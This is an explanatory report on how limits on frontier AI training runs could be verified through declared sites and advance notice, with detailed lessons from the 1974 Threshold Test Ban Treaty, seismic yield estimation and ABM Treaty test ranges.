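# Verifying limits on frontier AI development through declared sites and advance notification

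## How a limit can be checked by confining an activity to declared sites

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, in data centres that hold tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Some researchers fear that these models could help people make weapons of mass destruction or could escape human control, so they have proposed that states agree to limit how large the models may grow or how fast developers may build them. A state that accepts such a limit will want to know whether its rivals are keeping to it too. Krawec, in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, defines verification as the process of confirming whether actors comply with the rules they agreed to.

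An old arms control method for checking a limit is to restrict where the limited activity may take place. The parties agree on the limit, such as a maximum size, and on a short list of declared sites, the only places where the activity is allowed. A fixed time before each activity, the party responsible sends an advance notification of its place, date and size. The other side or an international body then measures the activity with instruments or through an on-site inspection. It also searches for the activity everywhere else, mostly with national technical means, the treaty term for a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their underground nuclear tests in this way. For AI, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a related scheme in which a developer would notify its host government or an international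 body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the computers would check the notice before granting access.

A list of declared sites makes a limit easier to check. Without one, a checker who detects signs of activity anywhere in a country has to work out how large the activity was and whether it broke the limit. With one, the checker only has to measure size at the declared sites, where instruments can be installed and calibrated in advance. Anywhere else, any activity of the limited kind is a violation, so a signal too faint to yield an estimate of size may still be enough to reveal one. Advance notification applies the same approach to timing. An unannounced activity at a declared site is a violation whatever its size, and an announced one comes with a figure that the checker can compare with the instrument readings.

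A forum post, *If you can't trust then verify*, gives an example of measurement at a known site. For two decades, American inspectors stood outside a Russian missile factory and X-rayed every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors checked the output of an American plant in Utah. Because the inspectors knew which gate to watch, they could start with a simple size check.

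This logic applies only partly to AI. Nuclear explosions are rare, but ordinary businesses, universities and households run AI software all the time, so no agreement could treat every AI computation outside declared sites as a violation. An AI agreement therefore also needs a threshold, lower than the limit itself, for what may exist outside those sites. Drafters could set this threshold as a number of connected chips. Any group of chips above it would be a covered chip cluster, which its owner must declare. An undeclared cluster would be a violation even if no one could tell what it was computing.

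These checks do not produce certainty. Monitoring gathers evidence, and verification is the judgement governments make about whether that evidence fits the agreement. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban, while Washington asked for seven. The numbers reflected how much doubt each government thought it could tolerate, rather than a seismologist's recommendation.

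### Training runs, chips and FLOP

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. In a training run, the developer's software works through data and adjusts these numbers until the model predicts the data well. Developers usually start with pre-training, one long run over a huge body of text, and follow it with further training that shapes the model for conversation, reasoning or the use of software tools. Running the finished model to produce outputs is called inference. Training and inference can use the same AI chips, which are processors built for this kind of arithmetic, such as Nvidia's widely used H100. Fast network links join the chips into a cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, distinguishes a cluster from a data centre, the building that houses one or more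 clusters. The distinction matters to an inspector because an undeclared cluster could sit inside a well-known data centre.

The usual measure of a run's size is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Chip makers quote speeds in FLOP per second, so the size of a run is speed multiplied by time. Take 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly that of an H100. Suppose the run lasts 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, and gets 40% of the peak speed out of the chips:

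100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The 40% figure is an assumption. No large run reaches the chips' peak speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. A worked example in the European Commission's guidelines on its AI Act gives a similar rate. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the Commission equates 370,000 hours on H100 chips with 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per chip per second, compared with 4 × 10¹⁴ in the calculation above.

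Counting chips and days gives a checker only an upper limit on the computation performed. At full speed, the same cluster could perform 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, two and a half times the declared run. The checker therefore also has to find out how close to full speed the chips ran. Even at the declared run's average speed, the cluster would take just under three days to pass 10²⁵ FLOP, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities".

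A training run's total compute can also be estimated from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Training a standard model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or piece of a word in the training data. The Commission's guidelines include a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, and multiplying those by six gives the 7.5 × 10²² FLOP that PPC Land reports. By the same rule, a run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP could train a trillion-parameter model on about 52 trillion tokens. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, suggests comparing this estimate with the one from the hardware as one test of a declared figure. If the two differ widely, someone has misstated the chips, the model or the data. The comparison is harder for complex model designs, where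 the rule of six may not hold.

Although the worry is about what models can do, Erben and colleagues give three reasons for counting the operations used to train them (training compute). Training compute correlates with capability, developers can estimate it before they start, and outsiders can check it, potentially without seeing proprietary information. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that data and algorithms are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects that take up space and draw power, and a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones.

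Erben and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the correlation has weakened. Developers now get part of their gains by letting a model compute for longer at inference or by training it on data that other models generate, and the size of the original training run doesn't clearly reflect either.

### What would count as an AI "test"

A nuclear test ban has an obvious event to limit, but a limit on AI development could apply to any of several activities. Whether declared sites can work depends largely on which one is chosen.

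Large training runs suit the design best. Daley calls such a run a reasonably visible industrial event because it needs chips, power and coordination, and can leave evidence before the model is complete. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, builds on this by capping runs and requiring a report with the training code, the data and an estimate of total FLOP. Concealing a training run is more rewarding than concealing a nuclear test, because the run produces the model itself, which its owner can copy at once. Weapon designers learn from a nuclear test whether a device works, but they must still build the arsenal. If the checker finds out about a training run only afterwards, Daley writes, the finding "provides information, not a warning". This is a strong reason to require notice before the run and measurement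 during it.

A cap on runs also needs a rule for further training. Under a cap of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP per run, a developer could train the same model in three runs of 10²⁶ each, for a total of 3 × 10²⁶, and still technically comply. Erben and colleagues recommend counting, by default, all computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters of a deployed model. This total excludes inference, so a compliant developer can still gain capability by using more computation for each answer. For this reason, Daley treats the large run as a warning indicator that agreements can use for now, and expects the monitored quantity to change with the technology.

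Research experiments are much harder to confine to declared sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an investigation of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers worked out about half of them with less than the equivalent of eight H100 chips, or around 10²¹ FLOP. At the speeds used above, eight chips would perform that much computation in less than four days, and the 100,000-chip cluster would do it in 25 seconds. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of eight chips in the world. Many ideas that look good in small experiments fail in large ones, so a developer who wants to know which ideas survive needs far more computation and becomes easier to detect. But a limit on experiments has to rest mostly on other evidence. Scher's catalogue of 28 mechanisms relies heavily on people, through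 whistleblowing, interviews and auditors inside companies. This approach is more feasible while humans do most of the research, since Scher puts the number of relevant researchers at perhaps tens of thousands. AI systems that do research themselves would be easier to copy and harder to find.

A capability evaluation, in which someone runs a finished model on tasks to see what it can do, is closest in purpose to a weapon test, but it is a poor target for a limit. It happens after the model exists, it can look like ordinary inference, and a government worried about dangerous models would want more evaluations, not fewer. In the scheme that Baker and colleagues propose, evaluations are one of the checker's tools.

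### Four checking tasks

Baker and colleagues break verification into four tasks, numbered 1.A to 2.B. A "Prover" is the company or state that wants to show its compliance, and a "Verifier" checks it. The Prover declares which large clusters it owns and what it uses them for. The table lists what the Verifier must establish, with examples of how the operator of the 100,000-chip cluster might cheat.

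| Task | What the Verifier must establish | A way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | The Prover reported its declared work accurately | Submit training code or data that differ from what the chips really processed |
| 1.B | The declared work has the properties that the rules require | Report the run honestly and hope nobody notices that it lacked a required approval |
| 2.A | No other large-scale work runs on declared clusters | Train a second model in chip time that the declaration leaves out |
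| 2.B | No undeclared large clusters exist | Install 20,000 chips in a building that appears on no list |

The list of declared sites separates 2.B from the other tasks. At the declared sites, 2.A covers the gap between 3.1 × 10²⁶ and 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the worked example. The Verifier has to satisfy itself that the missing operations were idle or wasted chip time and not another model. Engineers can work on the tasks separately. For instance, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses 1.A and 2.A by recording the traffic in and out of a data centre, but does not address 1.B or the question of which work the rules should allow.

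The regime's chance of catching a violation, however, is roughly that of its weakest task, because a Prover who means to cheat will choose the route least likely to be discovered. Suppose a Verifier would catch nine cheats in ten at 1.A, 1.B and 2.A but only two in ten at 2.B. The regime's detection rate against a rational cheat is then about 20%, and better instruments at the declared sites would not raise it. Baker and colleagues point out that this rule of thumb does not cover a cheat who commits a small violation under several tasks at once. They suggest a buffer, such as setting each task's threshold at half the overall threshold.

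Nuclear history suggests that 2.B is the biggest concern. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that an inspection system designed around declared nuclear facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although the weapons programmes involved all came to light or ended before they produced a weapon. The strongest later systems have no known major failures. This is encouraging, but the record would not include undetected violations, and Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious cheating against each of those systems.

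Baker and colleagues define all four tasks as concerning work on the scale of thousands of high-end chips over several months. Two thousand chips running for 90 days at the speeds above would perform about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Baker and colleagues do not claim that a Verifier could check activity far below that scale, which includes most of the experiments that Scher worries about.

### Safeguards inside a state and verification between states

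Panda and McKeon (2026), who both come from the nuclear field, argue in *Trust, but P(verify)* that the "nuclear verification" writers on AI often cite as a precedent was two quite different practices. Under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which work inside a state, inspectors check that a civilian nuclear programme is civilian and aim to detect in good time any diversion of a significant quantity of material that could go into a weapon. Arms control verification takes place between states, each of which judges whether the other is keeping to the restrictions both accepted, using means that range from very intrusive inspections to entirely remote sensors.

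A declared site serves a different purpose under safeguards than under arms control. Under safeguards, the site is a legitimate business, and the inspector's concern is that something will be diverted to a forbidden use. In arms control, the site may be where a rival carries out the activity the agreement limits, and the inspector's presence is a security risk for the host. Panda and McKeon also stress that the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification were political, and they expect the same for AI. So far the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have neither practice. In September 2026 they agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, but *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) points out that these restrain neither side and include no verification.

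A cap on training runs would probably need both. Companies own many of the clusters, so someone has to check their declared work much as the IAEA checks a civilian reactor. But under a US-Chinese cap, each government would fear that the other was training a model in secret, perhaps through one of those companies. Baker and colleagues note that an inspector might find a violation at a company and be unable to tell whether the state was behind it. They suggest making each government responsible for reporting violations on its own territory. If a government fails to report a violation it could reasonably have detected, the other side may treat that failure as a sign of complicity.

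## Nuclear test sites and the 150-kiloton limit

The 1963 dispute over three or seven inspections arose because distant seismometers record earthquakes as well as underground explosions. The United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States expected that nobody would be able to classify some signals from Soviet territory. Inspectors would have visited the places where those signals originated, but the two governments never agreed on the number of visits. The treaty they signed on 5 August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each government could detect violations without inspectors on the other's territory. Underground tests remained legal, and both governments moved their testing underground.

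The two sides also disagreed about how to interpret seismic signals. In March 1960 Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of chemical explosive underground in Kyrgyzstan. The Soviet delegation at the test ban talks reported that the blast was seismically equivalent to 5 kilotons (the energy of 5,000 tons of TNT) fired under the conditions of an early Nevada test. The American physicist Albert Latter rejected the claim because it lacked confirming details. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, find the Soviet report understandable in light of later research. An explosion in Central Asia produces a stronger seismic signal than an equal one in Nevada. In the 1980s this difference led the US government to accuse the Soviet Union of breaking a treaty.

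### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

President Nixon and General Secretary Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. It limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) gives the fullest account of the treaty's history. Van der Vink and Paine both favoured tighter limits on testing, and they judge the governments involved harshly. According to them, the two leaders had failed to agree on strategic arms and wanted the summit to produce some other agreement.

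The director of the US arms control agency recommended a limit of 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviet side could answer, Secretary of State Kissinger learned overnight that the defence secretary insisted on at least 150, so Kissinger raised the offer. Seismic stations outside the testing country could readily monitor any of the three levels, so seismology had little to do with the choice. Van der Vink and Paine think 150 was chosen because it disrupted the American weapons programme least.

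The limit took effect only on 31 March 1976, which left both sides almost two years to test above it. The United States used the time to test warhead prototypes with two to seven times the permitted yield, and assumed that the Soviet Union was doing the same. Any cap announced well before it takes effect, including a cap on AI training runs, encourages developers to rush through work that it will prohibit.

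The treaty relied on declared sites and advance notice of every explosion for verification. The parties were also to exchange the boundaries of the testing areas and information about their geology, such as the rock's density and water content and the depth of the water table. For each geophysically distinct area, each side would provide the yields and other data from two tests so that the other could calibrate its instruments. After a test, the testing side would supply the coordinates of the explosion.

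Weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so the parties agreed in a separate understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would be grounds for consultation but would not count as violations. A companion treaty of 1976 closed a loophole by applying the 150-kiloton limit to individual explosions for industrial purposes such as excavation.

The United States and the Soviet Union, however, were to exchange calibration data only on ratification, and the United States did not ratify for more than a decade. President Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate because he wanted a complete ban and feared that opponents would attach conditions to a lesser one. President Reagan's administration refused to ratify without better verification. Some senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough, but the data that would have reduced their doubts was due only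 after they approved the treaty. The two countries exchanged the data in June 1988. Between the effective date and ratification in 1990, the United States carried out about 220 underground explosions and the Soviet Union about 278, while both governments said that they were observing the limit.

### Reading a yield from a seismogram

Estimating a yield from a distance takes two steps. Seismologists first measure the explosion's P waves, the compression waves that travel through the body of the Earth and usually arrive first. At each station they take the largest amplitude A in the first few seconds, in nanometres of ground motion, and the period T of that wave in seconds. The magnitude is

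magnitude = log(A/T) + C

where the logarithm is to base 10 and C corrects for distance. They average this figure over many stations. Because the scale is logarithmic, one unit of magnitude means a tenfold difference in amplitude.

Seismologists then convert magnitude into yield with a formula fitted to past explosions of known yield. The conversion depends on local geology. The upper mantle under Nevada is hot, and hot rock absorbs P waves, so distant stations receive a weaker signal. The rock under the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, absorbs much less. American seismologists had taken their formula from tests in Nevada and from French tests in the Sahara, where the rock has similar properties.

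Khalturin and colleagues give published relations for both places, with Y as the yield in kilotons and the explosion in hard rock or below the water table:

Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Take a Soviet test exactly at the limit. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so the magnitude at Semipalatinsk is 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176 = 6.08. An analyst who knows only the Nevada relation solves it for the yield:

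log Y = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.67, so Y ≈ 467 kilotons

A 150-kiloton explosion has a seismic magnitude of 5.68 in Nevada but 6.08 at the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk. Seismologists call this difference of 0.40 the magnitude bias. An analyst who estimated Soviet yields from Nevada data without correcting for it would conclude that a legal 150-kiloton test was more than three times over the limit.

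American officials had seen the effect on their own territory. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device on an Alaskan island, where the rock also absorbs little seismic energy, and the Nevada formula gave an estimated yield of 300 kilotons.

A single test site can need more than one correction. Ringdal (1989) compared two explosions of published yield in the south-western and north-eastern parts of the Shagan River area, where the Soviet Union held many of its larger tests, and found a difference of 0.13 magnitude units. On the Semipalatinsk relation, that changes the estimated yield by a factor of about 1.5. Two explosions are limited evidence, but Ringdal notes that earlier work using another method found a difference of 0.15 units. Differences like this are why the 1974 treaty called for calibration data from every distinct testing area and not just one pair of yields per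 country.

### What a "factor of two" allowed

When the parties signed the treaty, American officials described their method as accurate to within a factor of two. If a country conducted many tests of exactly 150 kilotons, 95% of the estimates would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, more than half between 118 and 190, and one in 40 above 300. Because the estimates would centre on 150, a country testing at the limit would appear to exceed it about half the time, even if the analysts had corrected perfectly for the rock.

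The error had two parts. The bias between sites pushed every estimate in the same direction, so averaging more tests would not have removed it, but a few announced yields from the Soviet site would have. The rest was random scatter, which analysts could reduce by combining independent measurements of the same explosion, for instance from P waves, surface waves and waves trapped in the Earth's crust. Two independent methods, each good to a factor of two, give a joint uncertainty of a factor of about 1.6, and three give about 1.5. Surface waves and crust-trapped waves are weaker in small explosions, and stations inside the Soviet Union would have recorded them better.

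Random error in yield estimates also does little to protect a country that cheats. Van der Vink and Paine point out that a 300-kiloton test has about one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 kilotons or less, and the same chance of being measured at more than 600. By the same arithmetic, a 200-kiloton test would appear legal about one time in five. If the errors were independent, the chance of three such tests all appearing legal would be less than one in a hundred. The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted the factor-of-two uncertainty on this reasoning. They expected to notice a sustained programme above the limit, and judged that a single undetected violation would bring little military gain.

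### The charges of Soviet violations

As soon as the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force centre that monitored foreign tests began to report Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested in private, and Moscow denied the claims. In 1977 the centre's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction for bias, but recommended one only about half as large as the seismic data indicated. Van der Vink and Paine attribute this to caution, since a small correction made it unlikely that the United States would underestimate a Soviet test. It also left a greater risk of mistaking legal tests for violations than the full correction would have.

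Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, put the official correction at 0.2 magnitude units and the correct value for Semipalatinsk at about 0.45. The table applies several corrections to the legal 150-kiloton test from the calculation above.

| Correction to the magnitude | Yield read from the Nevada relation |
|---|---|
| None | 467 kilotons |
| 0.20, the official value from 1977 | 264 kilotons |
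| 0.35, the lowest value Evernden and Marsh considered plausible | 173 kilotons |
| 0.40, the value that fits these two relations | 150 kilotons |
| 0.45, the value Evernden and Marsh preferred for Semipalatinsk | 130 kilotons |

Even with the official correction, a test at the 150-kiloton limit looked like a gross violation. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

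Evernden and Marsh estimated the bias in several ways without visiting the Soviet site. Rayleigh waves, which travel along the surface, hardly depend on how hot the mantle is. For 33 Soviet explosions, the Nevada P-wave formula gave yields three to four times those from Rayleigh waves, and a correction of 0.45 made the Semipalatinsk figures agree. P waves also travel more slowly through rock that weakens them, so arrival times printed in Soviet seismological bulletins provided a separate estimate of the correction, also 0.45, with a stated error of 0.02.

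They also compared the two countries' testing programmes. If the Soviet magnitudes needed no correction, the Soviet Union had held no tests between 10 and 14 kilotons in its first three years of underground testing and had concentrated on yields of 80 to 112 kilotons. That would be a strange way to develop hydrogen bombs, whose first stage both countries probably tested at 10 to 30 kilotons. With a correction near 0.45, the Soviet pattern resembled the American one. This argument assumes that the two countries designed their weapons in similar ways, so it is weaker evidence than the seismic measurements.

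Even with the larger correction, five big explosions after 1978 still came out above the 150-kiloton limit, at 155 to 195 kilotons and averaging about 175. Evernden and Marsh suspected that the local rock or small errors in the curves explained the high readings, though they admitted that nobody had yet demonstrated this. They also saw no technical advantage for the Soviet Union in testing at 175 kilotons rather than 150. Van der Vink and Paine add that all the Soviet readings fell within the scatter expected from tests of 150 kilotons or less. The evidence is therefore strong against tests at 300 or 400 kilotons, but it could not exclude a few at 170.

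The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued for the accusing side. It called any assumption about bias "at best an educated guess" and objected that Carter had introduced one instead of confronting Moscow. It added that tests in the same area share the same bias, so analysts can compare them with each other accurately, and that most of the suspicious tests came from Shagan River. The comparison shows which tests were larger, but analysts need to know the yield of at least one to work out how large the others were. A shared bias would also produce this cluster of high readings at one site.

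Some officials went further and treated doubt about Soviet compliance as evidence of violations. In June 1988 the director of the US arms control agency told Congress that the United States considered violations likely because it could not verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt. But measurements too imprecise to prove compliance could not prove a violation either.

### The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988

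The Reagan administration wanted to measure yields at the test site. Its method, CORRTEX, used an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the nuclear device. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and a recorder on the surface tracked how fast the cable shortened. Analysts calculated the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock. The administration expected the results to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons in familiar kinds of rock.

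CORRTEX had its own weaknesses. An error of one metre in the distance between cable and device could shift an estimate near 150 kilotons by about 50 kilotons. The device's position inside its canister could change the apparent yield by a factor of three or four, and the materials packed around it could change it by another 20–30%. To get an accurate result, visitors therefore had to learn a good deal about how the host had packed and placed its weapon. The method also required preparation at a known hole, so it could not detect a secret test elsewhere.

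The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, concluded that well-calibrated seismic methods would be about as accurate. Administration witnesses called the study flawed, but according to van der Vink and Paine, they never supplied technical evidence when a congressional committee asked for it. Van der Vink directed the study, so he is not a neutral source.

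The two governments then agreed to try the methods side by side at each other's test sites. On 17 August 1988, several dozen Soviet scientists visited the Nevada Test Site to watch CORRTEX measure an American explosion. It read about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty's 150-kiloton limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations, the kind of instrument American officials had dismissed, showed 140 kilotons, as planned. The State Department declared that the test conformed to the treaty. This was reasonable, because a factor of 1.3 around 140 kilotons gives a range of 108 to 182, but Washington had been slow to make the same sort of allowance for Soviet tests.

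The Soviet test followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September, with American instruments beside the explosion. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification*, Sykes and Ekstrom calculated a yield of 113 kilotons from surface and body waves, very close to the on-site results. Their uncertainty was a factor of 1.28 at the 68% confidence level, or roughly 88 to 145 kilotons. Their calibration curves predated the test, so the match supported both the curves and earlier conclusions that the Soviet Union had kept to the limit.

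The experiment thus gave the United States a measured yield at the main Soviet site, which it had lacked because the treaty was unratified. The Soviet Union also handed over the yields of five earlier tests. The US government refused to publish them despite Soviet permission, so outside scientists had to find other data. In 1989 a Soviet journal listed the yields of many past explosions, and a seismic station in Norway had recorded crustal waves from four of the more recent ones. All four measurements matched the listed yields to within 30%, the accuracy that the administration claimed for CORRTEX.

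One 113-kiloton explosion could not prove the size of every earlier test, especially at a site where the rock varied. But in its February 1990 annual report on Soviet compliance, the U.S. administration stopped calling violations "likely" and said only that past evidence had suggested a number of tests above the limit.

### The 1990 Protocol

In 1990, the parties replaced the limited 1974 verification arrangements with a long protocol. The Senate consented to ratification on 25 September, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December.

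The Protocol required closer checks on tests with larger planned yields. Each year, each party told the other how many tests above 35 and above 50 kilotons it intended to hold. About 200 days before any such test, it had to give details including the planned date and location. Above 35 kilotons, the other side could send inspectors to check the geology around the explosion. Above 50 kilotons, it could measure the yield on site with a cable, as in CORRTEX, and record the explosion at designated seismic stations inside the testing country. For tests planned at 35 kilotons or less, each side relied on national technical means.

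Setting these triggers well below the 150-kiloton limit makes a false declaration hard to conceal. Suppose a state declares 49 kilotons to keep the measuring team away and then fires 151. It has understated the yield by a factor of three, which distant seismometers, the least accurate instrument, would probably detect even with an error of a factor of two. If the trigger were 140, a state could declare 139 and exceed the limit by a margin too small for those seismometers to detect. The long notice also allowed time to drill a hole to the right depth for the measuring team, ship in equipment and examine the rock before the explosion.

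American officials had spent most of a decade arguing for these rights over Soviet tests, but never got to use them once the treaty was in force. The last Soviet test was on Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic, on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before the Protocol took effect. The United States kept testing in Nevada until 1992, so only Moscow had the other side's tests to inspect.

Van der Vink and Paine suspect that delay was the purpose. They quote a former Pentagon official who wrote that colleagues valued CORRTEX because it was useless for checking a complete ban and because arguing about it would use up time. This shows what some officials wanted, but not that every official who doubted seismology was insincere. The seismic estimates of the 1970s were rough, and better data from the Soviet site did improve them. Still, published evidence for a larger correction had existed since the early 1970s,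 so a lack of scientific evidence doesn't explain why the dispute lasted so long.

### Why a ban at zero still leaves disputes

A complete ban looks simpler to check because any nuclear explosion, at a declared site or anywhere else, is a violation regardless of its yield. The difficulty is in detecting and identifying very small explosions. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that every monitoring network has some explosion size below which it cannot do this with high confidence, so even a total ban has a threshold in practice.

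According to the 1988 study, monitoring gets harder as yields fall. Stations outside the Soviet Union could monitor tests above 10 kilotons with high confidence. Most experts thought that a good network inside the country, backed by treaty restrictions, could monitor tests down to about 5 kilotons. The Office found no convincing evidence that anyone could reliably identify a hidden test below 1 or 2 kilotons.

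The main way to hide an underground nuclear test is decoupling, in which the tester explodes the device in a large cavity so that the rock absorbs less of the shock. This can shrink the signal by a factor of 70, or about 1.85 magnitude units, at low seismic frequencies. At higher frequencies the reduction is only a factor of roughly 7 to 10, which is one reason why nearby stations help. Under the yield-magnitude relation for Semipalatinsk, a 1-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of 4.45, and full decoupling would lower it to about 2.6. Figures from Khalturin and colleagues imply a similar magnitude for an ordinary mining blast that uses a few hundred tons of explosive, and industrial countries set off thousands of blasts between 100 and 1,000 tons each year. But mining engineers fire their charges in sequence, which weakens the signal, and seismic bulletins list about a hundredth as many blasts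 as people had expected from the tonnage alone.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions and has a worldwide monitoring network. The network's operators say it can detect explosions of roughly 500 tons or more, and smaller ones in some regions. Recent accusations concern tests around or below that size. In November 2025 President Trump said in a television interview that Russia and China were testing secretly underground. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide such tests. Another State Department official later pointed to a signal of magnitude 2.75 from around Lop Nur, China's known test site. China denied the charge.

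Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organisation, replied that its network had detected nothing that day consistent with a nuclear weapon test. The organisation later acknowledged two very small seismic events, twelve seconds apart, and said that the data alone could not establish their cause. A magnitude of 2.75 could come from a few tons of well-placed explosive, a small earthquake or a decoupled test of about a kiloton. The location of Lop Nur is already known, so the quickest way to learn more would be to send inspectors. The treaty allows such inspections only once it enters into force, which still requires ratification by several states, including the United States and China.

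## Missile test ranges and launch notification

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union restricted systems that use radars and interceptor missiles to shoot down incoming nuclear warheads. Each country could deploy ABM systems in only two small areas, soon cut to one, with no more than 100 launchers in each. An interceptor on its launcher looks much the same whether it is there for testing or for combat, so a large enough "test range" could have become an additional defended area.

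Article IV of the ABM Treaty exempted development and test equipment from the deployment limits only if it was "within current or additionally agreed test ranges". Each country could keep at most fifteen launchers across all its ranges, which was plenty for testing but too few to defend much. The cap didn't limit the number of tests, because a crew could reload a launcher and fire again. Similarly, a cap on the number of AI chips at a declared site wouldn't limit the total amount of computation unless it also limited how long the chips could run.

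The treaty went further for ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles, banning their development as well as their testing and deployment. Laboratory research remained legal. In practice, American officials took development to begin when a component was tested against a strategic missile or its parts in flight, the point at which the other side could observe it.

### The radar on Kamchatka

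The treaty did not name the test ranges. A month before the signing, the American delegation listed White Sands in New Mexico and Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific as the American ranges, and Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan as the only Soviet one. The Soviet delegation neither confirmed nor corrected the list. According to the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), it replied that the two sides had a common understanding of what a test range was, and that national means were enough to identify the current ones.

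In October 1975 the Soviet Union installed a new radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula, where its long-range missiles landed after test flights. The State Department described this in a July 1979 compliance report, reprinted in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). American analysts identified it as an ABM radar. If Kamchatka had not been an ABM test range when the ABM Treaty was signed in 1972, the Soviet Union had opened a new one without agreement. But an older ABM radar was already there at the signing, so Moscow could argue that the range was a current one.

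The United States did not think the radar's location mattered strategically, but it wanted to correct the record, so it raised the issue in the Standing Consultative Commission, a private US-Soviet body that the treaty had created for such questions. The Soviet side answered that a range with radar instruments had existed on Kamchatka on the day the treaty was signed. After further exchanges, it acknowledged that Kamchatka and Sary Shagan were its only two ABM test ranges. The commission's *Agreed Statement Regarding Certain Provisions of Articles II, IV, and VI* then named two ranges for each country.

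The settlement ended the dispute but weakened the American position on new ranges. In 1972 the United States had said that no ABM equipment could go to another range without prior agreement. Under the commission's statement, a country could give notice of a new range's location up to thirty days after construction began, not counting excavation. The range counted as "additionally agreed" once the other side had received the notice and any clarification it needed. For an AI agreement, the obvious precaution is to specify the declared sites' names and boundaries in the text before signing.

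A list of ranges also doesn't show what is tested on them. In 1973 and 1974 the United States observed that a radar for the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile, seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles as they flew into an ABM test range. The treaty forbade testing air defence equipment "in an ABM mode", to stop a country from turning its many anti-aircraft missiles into a nationwide missile defence. The radar might equally have been taking measurements for the range, which was legal. Moscow denied any violation, and the activity stopped shortly after the United States raised it. The commission later closed this loophole by barring the use of air defence radars at these ranges to measure strategic missiles in flight, even as range instruments.

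A state can also move equipment off a test range. In December 1987 President Reagan accused the Soviet Union of moving two radars from an ABM test range to an electronics plant in Gomel (Los Angeles Times, 1987). The charge depended on the radars' location, which is easier to establish than what a radar was doing on a particular day.

### Notice of missile launches

Offensive missiles raised a more urgent problem, since a test launch could look like the start of a nuclear attack. Early agreements required notice of only some launches. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (1988), a 1971 agreement required notice of launches that would leave national territory toward the other country. A 1972 agreement required warnings to ships and aircraft about danger zones at sea, but the warnings didn't have to mention missiles.

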